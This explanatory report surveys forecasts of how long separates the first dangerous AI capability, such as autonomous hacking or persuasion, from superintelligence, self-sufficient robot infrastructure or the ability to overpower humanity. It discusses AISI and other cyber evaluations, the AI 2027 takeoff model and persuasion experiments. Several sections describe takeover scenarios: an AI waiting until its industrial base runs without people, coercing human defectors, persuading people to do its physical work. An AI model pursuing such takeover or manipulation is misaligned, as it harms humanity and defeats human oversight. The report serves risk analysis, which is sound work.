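# Forecasts of the time between the first dangerous AI capability and the full set needed for catastrophe

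## What the interval is measured from and to

The interval runs from the first dangerous AI capability to the full set of capabilities that a global catastrophe would require. AI systems gain abilities unevenly, so a model may be able to break into computer networks, or write software better than any human programmer, while no AI can yet repair a power line. Forecasts for different parts of the interval range from a few months to many decades. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a good deal of it comes from forecasters choosing different start and end points. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, warns about this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She writes that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful" can easily double or triple the median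 forecast.

### Hacking a grid and running one

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against a simulated corporate network. The Decoder reported that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It failed at another simulation, which imitated the control technology of power plants and factories. By mid-May Mythos had completed that simulation too, in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

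AI can now attack a simulated plant, but running a real one takes different work. A hacker needs only one path through some software and can easily retry after a failed attempt, while a grid needs crews in every district to replace transformers and clear fallen trees off the lines indefinitely. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra describes what AIs would have to do to manage without people. To stay powered, they would have to operate swarms of robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. A model that blacked out a country might cut off its own electricity, and it would have no robot workforce to restore it.

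The length of the interval matters because people can use that time to correct faults. Suppose a model at today's level shuts down a chain of hospitals. The damage is serious, but humanity survives, still runs the power plants and chip factories that AI depends on, and can study what went wrong. People then need one correction cycle, which is the time it takes to notice a fault, understand it, fix it, test the fix and put it into use. The longer the interval, the more of these cycles fit into it, and a very short interval may not have room for even one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, made a similar point in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said slower transitions to superintelligence seem plausible but less pressing, "because we can do stuff about them later".

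### Where forecasters start the clock

A cyber threshold is the natural starting point for anyone worried about hacking, but there is no agreed level. Testers can choose a particular attack, such as the takeover of the simulated company, or use the hacking horizon, which is the length of hacking task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top five-person team takes. On a loose definition, the interval has already started. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the hacking abilities of current models led the US government to put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

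Most modellers instead measure the interval from a coding milestone, because AI that can write the code for its own successors may speed up everything that follows. The AI Futures Project has two such milestones, which are easy to confuse.

The automated coder is the lower threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company and replace its entire coding staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, though people may still be useful.

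*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, describes the superhuman coder as an AI that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. With 5% of its computing budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. On the podcast AXRP, Lifland offered an equivalent test, which is whether the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times as fast. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder as "similar but somewhat stronger" than the automated coder. A forecast of the time to superintelligence that starts from the automated coder therefore starts earlier, and will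 be longer than one that starts from the superhuman coder even if both assume the same speed of progress.

Cotra defines three more general thresholds for automation in a field. A field reaches adequacy when machines can make any progress in it without human help. Farming has never reached adequacy, because tractors would stand idle without people. A field reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output, as it would now in chess. The 2026 wording of the automated coder is in effect a parity test for coding, so it falls some way short of supremacy.

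Forecasting platforms use another start point, weakly general AI. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probability forecasts, this is a single system that passes a short list of tests in conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and a video game. None of these tests is physical, but the site's harder milestone, general AI, requires a system that can assemble a scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the criteria.

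### From coding to superintelligence, and past it

Besides coding, AI research involves choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls "research taste". A superhuman AI researcher has this skill as well as the coding ability, so it can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and more cheaply. This definition has also changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland required the same 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers as for the coder, while under the project's December 2025 model the AI only has to match the output of the company's best researchers.

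The research speedup from any of these systems is how many times faster AI software improves with the system's help than with human researchers alone. If one week with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the speedup is five. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to superintelligence.

Two milestones concern general cognitive ability. Top-expert-level AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice as large as the gap between the best humans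 and the median professional. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

Both tests use jobs that a person can do remotely from a computer, so an AI could pass either one even if there were hardly any useful robots.

For the physical side, Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could together keep making copies of themselves if every human died. This report calls it a self-sustaining robot workforce, although Cotra allows that AIs might become self-sufficient through some more exotic technology. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AIs could maintain a power plant but humans were still doing the maintenance when they all died, the AIs might not build the necessary robots in time.

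AI self-sufficiency also comes in weaker forms. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests measuring how many humans a given population of AIs still needs and how skilled those humans must be. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions.

The ability to overpower humanity is the end point closest to what people fear and the hardest to test. Cotra considered forecasting it but preferred self-sufficiency as a target, partly because people disagree about what would count as a takeover.

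### Which stretches get a forecast

Forecasters rarely estimate the whole interval, and different kinds of sources cover different parts of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Metaculus user casens (2021) asked about the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, and Metaculus has separate questions on the dates of weakly general and general AI. Binder starts from AI that can do human cognitive work and looks ahead to a fully automated economy, which he thinks could double its output roughly every year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start later still. They assume that robots can already do most manual tasks and estimate how quickly factories could produce them.

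| Start point | To superintelligence | To a self-sustaining robot workforce | To the ability to overpower humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Hacking tests date the start; takeoff models cover a later part | Hacking tests joined to robot production studies | Scenarios and expert judgement; this is the whole interval |
| Automated or superhuman coder | Takeoff models: Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI Futures Project | Individual experts' milestone forecasts, such as Cotra's in Planned Obsolescence | Scenarios such as AI 2027 |
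| Weakly general AI | Forecasting platforms: casens on Metaculus | Industrial studies with a later start: Binder, Denain and Rivière | Expert judgement |

The interval in the top row matters most to someone hoping to learn from early failures, but it has the least direct evidence. Estimating its length requires combining estimates for the shorter periods within it.

Stitching forecasts together is risky, partly because they rest on different assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training doesn't grow. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Metaculus forecasters aren't told to assume this and should allow for wars, pauses and regulation.

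### Medians, quartiles and 80% intervals

Most of these forecasts are probability distributions, which the forecasters summarize with two or three numbers. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the true answer is equally likely to fall below or above. The forecaster gives the true answer a 25% chance of falling below the lower quartile and a 25% chance of falling above the upper quartile.

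Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), for example, covers the time between weakly general AI and a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. In a February 2025 copy of the page, the median was about 19 months. The combined forecast gave a one in four chance of a gap shorter than 5 months, a one in four chance of one longer than about 98 months (just over eight years), and a nearly 15% chance of one longer than thirty years.

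An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so it is wider than the range between quartiles. A reader who compares one forecaster's quartiles with another's 80% interval will therefore see more disagreement than there is. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, with a median of mid-2032. (He moved the median to mid-2030 a few months later.) Such intervals typically extend much further after the median than before it, because progress can only go so fast but could take almost any length of time.

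Subtracting one median date from another also gives only a rough indication of the interval, because the result can differ from the median gap. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures. An AI that is dangerous at hacking appears in 2027, 2028 or 2030, and superintelligence follows in 2031, 2029 or 2032 respectively. The median dates are 2028 and 2031, which are three years apart, but the gaps are four years, one year and two years, so the median gap is two years.

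### Does superintelligence suffice?

The largest disagreement about the end point is whether AI could cause a global catastrophe through thinking ability alone or would also need to control physical production.

In AI 2027, AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 but waits until 2030 to kill almost everyone. Asked on AXRP why it waits, Lifland said that the point of no return had already come in late 2027. By then the AI has the situation under control, and it loses little by waiting until it is sure its industrial base can run without people. If he is right, the interval that matters ends with superintelligence, because by the time the robots arrive it is too late for anyone to correct anything.

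Others think an AI's dependence on people is a real barrier. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead", and replies that an AI that did this from anything like today's starting position would probably doom itself, because humans run the power plants. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes in Scientific American that his team concluded an AI could wipe out humanity only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could carry on without human support. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, likewise says an AI would first need robots that can build robots, with chip factories the hardest part, though it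 guesses that the whole build-up might take only around a year.

Some of this dispute disappears once the type of catastrophe is specified. Vermeer and AI Impacts write about extinction, where the case for requiring physical production is strong because an AI that kills the people who keep it running also destroys itself, unless it has found a substitute for them. Lifland's point of no return is about control. Cotra holds that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, but finds it plausible that they could take over the world and keep it while humans still did key physical jobs for them.

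Whether an AI that needs people for physical work can keep control of them probably depends on how many it needs. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious worry. Lee doubts it will fall that far before robots can do nearly everything. He can imagine an AI directing a society of humans through cameras and earpieces, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

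Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. For someone who shares Lee's view of robots, moving the end point from superintelligence to a self-sustaining workforce could add decades to the interval, far more than most arguments about takeoff speed would.

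## Cyber offence and persuasion as possible starting points

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, predicted in 2025 that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with biological weapons. He gave three reasons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking requires no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. (He also thought an early hacking scare would leave governments better prepared for bioweapons.)

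These are good reasons to expect that hacking will be the first danger people notice. They are weaker evidence that it will be the first dangerous ability to appear, because only the progress in coding concerns what AI can do. The supplies needed and the number of hackers affect how soon somebody uses the ability. A model might be able to help with a pathogen for a year before anyone with bad intentions tried to use it that way.

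The number of willing users has probably grown since Alexander wrote. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations. If its title is right, many people who could not have hacked anything on their own could now do damage.

### How AI 2027 forecast hacking ability

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, forecasts the growth of AI hacking ability by date. It starts from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden text. Dean estimated that the best model inside the leading American AI company could solve 40% of these problems in December 2024, with ten tries at each and at no greater cost than a human solver. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve that flattens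 near the maximum. Dean fitted such a curve and projected scores of 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026.

Because a test score cannot rise above 100%, Dean converted the scores into a hacking horizon. Each Cybench problem has a first-solve time, which is how long the fastest contest team took, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Real hacking jobs are harder than contest problems of the same length, partly because their goals are vaguer, so Dean treated solving nearly all contest problems of a given length as equivalent to solving half of real tasks of that length. He then divided the length by five, because contest organisers pick problems that have a solution, while a team on a real job might have to try about five approaches before one worked. By this method, an AI that solves even the 25-hour Cybench problems has a hacking horizon of 5 hours.

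The factor of five is a guess, and the result depends directly on it. If a team on a real job typically needed only two attempts, the same Cybench score would give a horizon of 12.5 hours.

Once AI can solve all of Cybench, the test cannot measure further improvement. For 2027, Dean assumed that hacking ability would rise with the research speedup, and used the scenario's forecast of that speedup to extend the series.

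| Date | Hacking horizon | Growth since previous date | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | | |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5-fold in 12 months | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 6-fold in 12 months | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 4.8-fold in 4 months | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 17-fold in 4 months | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 500-fold in 4 months | 2 weeks |

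On these figures, AI could by August 2027 do in one working day the hacking tasks that would take 250 top professionals a day. The December figure is equivalent to about 100 years of full-time work for a team of five.

The acceleration in 2027 comes entirely from the assumed link between the hacking horizon and the research speedup. In AI 2027, the speedup rises from 2 to 5, then 25, then 1,000 over those twelve months. At each of the three steps, the horizon grows by about the speedup's growth factor raised to the power 1.7. Between August and December, for example, the speedup grows 40-fold, and 40 to the power 1.7 is about 530, close to the 500-fold jump in the table. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would reach only 30 hours in December 2027 and would not reach 200,000 hours until late 2032.

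The length of the interval depends on which hacking threshold starts it. AI 2027 puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, which is about a year after the 5-hour threshold and about four months after the 400-hour one. The same assumed burst of AI research produces both the late hacking milestones and superintelligence, so the short gap after the 400-hour mark isn't a separate finding about hacking. Someone who doubts the burst has no reason to believe the date of either.

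The tie is plausible up to a point, because hacking is close to coding and faster AI research should produce models that are better at both. But success at hacking also depends on the target. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch their own flaws, and Dean tentatively expected that by 2028 the contest would be approaching a limit that favours defence. In a January 2025 poll of about ten security workshop participants, the typical answer was that American AI would need a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as China's to gain an extra month's lead through sabotage within three months. An AI with a long horizon may therefore do much less damage if the other side's AI has one nearly as long. A horizon of 200,000 hours is also hard to interpret in practice, since nobody can time a human team on a task that takes a century.

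### What testers measured in 2026

Nobody has published a measurement of the hacking horizon exactly as Dean defined it. Several groups have measured something similar, using different tasks, human baselines and success rates.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, and that this length, the 50% horizon, was doubling about every five months. Peters estimated the human times rather than measuring them. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later did a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models Lyptus tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of two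 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, so the larger budget made about as much difference as ten months of progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter success rate. Its May 2026 paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens, where length is the time a single expert needs. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were then well above both trends.

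AISI could not say how far above, because its tasks were too short. Only six of them took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit.

METR ran into a similar ceiling with an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tasks cover software engineering and machine learning as well as cybersecurity, so the estimate doesn't measure hacking alone. The human times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the task, and who probably took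 longer than someone who does such work every day.

Comparing these results with Dean's forecast requires a guess about how much faster a top team of five works than a single expert. If the team is five times as fast, the Lyptus results for models released in February 2026 imply a hacking horizon of between 36 minutes and about two hours, depending on the token budget. A smooth curve through Dean's figures gives a little over an hour for that month, so the forecast was roughly accurate at that point. Two months later, Mythos Preview could reliably do tasks that take one expert twelve hours, or the team about 2.4 hours. Dean's curve doesn't reach 2.4 hours until July, and Mythos Preview's 50% horizon would be longer still. On this assumption, progress was at least three months ahead of the forecast. If top teams are ten times as fast as one expert, however, the twelve-hour tasks show only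 that Mythos Preview was not far behind the forecast.

Later results also suggest that Dean's figure for the end of 2026 was not too high. On 1 December AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, which took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users wouldn't get the same results.

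Those are hours of machine time and don't show how long a human team would have needed. Still, the part of Dean's series that he based on hacking tests has been fairly accurate so far. The steep part begins after December 2026 and is still untested.

### Did the interval begin in April 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The date of the announcement is an obvious candidate if a single date is to mark the start of the interval.

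In independent tests, AISI said, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on AISI's simulated company network, double the earlier version's rate. Anthropic had expected a lead of six to eighteen months, but within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

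The events of April also fit the idea that one dangerous capability arrives first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos's hacking skills had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". He argued that its other abilities did not seem similarly alarming, though nobody could be sure.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills that an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

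For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. According to the review, some people saw little difference between the two models because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate them.

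The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview, which then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploits was large but the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain.

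A seven-month jump is large by the standards of benchmarks, but on the old trend, models would have reached the same level around November 2026. So even if Mythos Preview broke from the trend, using the jump instead of the trend to set the start date changes it by well under a year.

The starting point could also be placed earlier. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was notably better in February 2026. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. If the threshold is AI doing most of the work in a serious real attack, the interval began in autumn 2025.

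The case for a later date seems stronger when the concern is catastrophe. The company network that Mythos Preview took over was small and weakly defended, and AISI's test began after the attacker had a way in. No cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, one level below Critical. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. In its September launch announcement, which Goryachev quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

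Even this may be too early for the best-defended targets. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, although OpenAI's definition uses the word "hardened" without specifying a degree. Zero Energy later gave the rating some support because it was a much better defended network than the one in the April tests. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the latest change a "major step change" in offensive capability.

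Access matters as well as ability. AISI found that the best model with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, was four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, people outside Project Glasswing could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026.

April 2026 is a reasonable start date for the ability to build exploits quickly and take over weakly defended networks. September to December 2026 is more reasonable for attacks on well-defended networks. This five-to-eight-month difference hardly matters if a self-sustaining robot workforce is decades away. In a scenario like AI 2027, where superintelligence follows a superhuman coder within a year, the difference could be more than half of the time available.

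### Persuasion

Some people also expect persuasion to become dangerous early. In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to some very strange outcomes. If he is right, dangerous persuasion would emerge near the beginning of the interval.

Alexander was more cautious. The AI 2027 team debated whether to include superhuman persuasion and "weakly" predicted that it is possible. Alexander's argument is about what a superintelligence could do, so unlike Altman's prediction, it doesn't imply that persuasion will come before general ability.

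Alexander observes that charisma varies among people along something like a bell curve, with a few extraordinary talents such as Bill Clinton at the far end. The curve thins out gradually towards that end. If there were a natural limit just above Clinton's level, many people would crowd together just below it, just as good runners would all finish together if nothing could move faster than 15 miles per hour. The gradual thinning suggests that the best human level depends on how many humans there are, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the highest level possible. Alexander adds that even an AI that only matched the best humans could combine the skills of a charmer, a strategist and a celebrity.

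This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the human maximum, but it doesn't show how far above that maximum the ceiling is or how soon AI could get there. It also treats persuasion as a property of the persuader. The limit may come from the listener, who has prior beliefs, has friends with other opinions and can end the conversation. A better speaker can overcome some of that resistance, but a bell curve of speakers' persuasive ability doesn't show how much.

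#### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes what was probably the largest AI persuasion experiment of 2025. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and the researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and those in the treatment groups discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

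Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the set-ups that persuaded more also tended to produce more false claims. These results are some evidence against the fear that AI will learn to exploit each person's individual psychology. But they also mean that a developer could make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it more intelligent, which is roughly what Altman's prediction requires.

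Effects on voters were smaller in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. Americans probably had firmer opinions about two familiar candidates, which fits the idea that the limit on persuasion depends largely on the listener.

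Neither experiment shows whether AI is more persuasive than a human. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without this information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. The effect of personal information conflicts somewhat with the much larger British experiment, where personal tailoring made little difference.

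On a loose reading, Altman's prediction has already come true, because GPT-4 could outdo an ordinary person in a short online debate while being far from superhuman in general. But its opponents were not trained negotiators or politicians. These experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

#### What would count as dangerous?

Getting someone to help cause a catastrophe is much harder than moving them 16 points on a survey scale. The participants had agreed to the conversation and lost nothing by changing their answers. A dangerous persuader would have to get people to act, perhaps by convincing an engineer to hand over a password or an official to approve a project they would normally reject.

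OpenAI proposed thresholds of this kind in December 2023, in the first version of its safety framework. A model would rate High if it were as persuasive as someone able to change the course of a country, for instance by significantly affecting elections. It would rate Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The experiments are far from testing the Critical level. They come closer to testing the High level, since a shift of a few points could decide a tight election. But an AI would first have to get millions of voters to talk to it, and the other side could use AI too.

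The more worrying possibility for the interval may be that persuasion makes up for missing abilities, since an AI without robots could talk people into doing its physical work. Alexander notes that an AI could use persuasion before the economy is automated, including to win support for automating it. Persuasion would then matter mainly because it could end the interval sooner, whether or not it was the first dangerous capability. But he doesn't think the scenario depends on persuasion, and says it would change little if superhuman persuasion turned out to be impossible.

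Neither Altman nor Alexander gives a date for a persuasion threshold. Altman gave an order of events without a year. The closest thing to a date in Alexander's account is the arrival of superintelligence, which would be too late for persuasion to serve as an early starting point. Dean's supplement has a series of dated estimates for hacking but nothing similar for persuasion.

A dangerous level of persuasion might also be harder to notice than a dangerous level of hacking. Testers can see whether a break-in worked, but a person who has been persuaded may believe they changed their mind on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had set the clearest thresholds for persuasion, removed it from the abilities its framework tracks, so it no longer rates its models against those thresholds.

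## The one-year gap in the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of a short gap is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The team now uses a newer model that gives longer gaps, but the original method is simple enough to check by hand.

In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. This progression takes nine months, and robots and the takeover come later. Dangerous hacking arrives only slightly earlier, in February, when the company's previous model is a little worse than the best human hackers but thousands of copies can attack at once.

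These dates did not come directly from a calculation. The team used its numerical forecast to help space the milestones, but otherwise mainly to explain its reasoning. Lifland told AXRP that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes.

The numerical forecast is also somewhat slower than the story. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months later. Their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so they also give at least a one in ten chance that the gap lasts more than seventy years, if computing power stops growing.

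### Dividing human years by a speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland split the takeoff into three stages by adding a milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one.

AI 2027 first estimates how long the company's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without the new AI or extra computing power. The median estimates for the three steps are 4, 19 and 95 years. It then assigns each milestone a research speedup of 5 times for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

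Lifland gave a simplified version on the podcast, in which three years of human work at five times the speed takes three fifths of a year. In the full method, the speedup rises between one milestone and the next because the AI keeps improving. The rise is exponential, so between the first two milestones the speedup is 5 at the start, about 11 when half the work is done and 25 at the end.

Suppose a leg needs H human-only years and the speedup goes from a to b. When a fraction x of the work is done, the speedup is a × (b/a)^x, and each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by that speedup. Adding up the pieces gives

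time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first leg this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 4 × 0.16 / 1.609, which is 0.40 years.

| Leg | Human-only years (80% range) | Speedup | Calculated time | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
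| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |
| Total | 118 | | 0.86 years | about 1.1 years |

The calculated total is about ten months, which would put superintelligence in January 2028.

The formula above assumes that the speedup grows with the work done. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the interpolation as exponential "over time", which could mean that the speedup grows with calendar time instead. The legs would then take 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years. The simulated medians for the second and third legs are 0.3 and 0.16 years, so the formula uses the right reading. The simulated first leg is shorter than the formula's 0.40 years because 15% of the runs skip it. Including those runs lowers the calculated median to about 0.33 years.

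(One printed figure does not fit. They put the top of the 80% range for the second leg at 56 years, but 380 human-only years come to about six, and their range for the date itself ends in 2034. They probably meant 5.6.)

If the speedup stayed at its starting value throughout each leg instead of rising, the total would be nearly two years.

The simulated median is about three months longer than the calculated total because each leg can exceed its median by far more than it can fall short of it. In many runs, at least one leg is much longer than its median, which pushes the median total above the sum of the medians. The third leg has a median of two months, but the median dates for its start and end, November 2027 and April 2028, are five months apart.

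Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume a correlation of 0.8 between the lengths of the two legs, so a slow first leg tends to go with a slow second one. This limits the effect, because the median total would equal the sum of the medians if the two lengths always rose and fell together.

### Where the human-only years come from

Lifland called the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. No company will build a superhuman coder and then forbid its staff to use it, so nobody can observe these years directly. Kokotajlo had some ideas about the early part, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to the later milestones.

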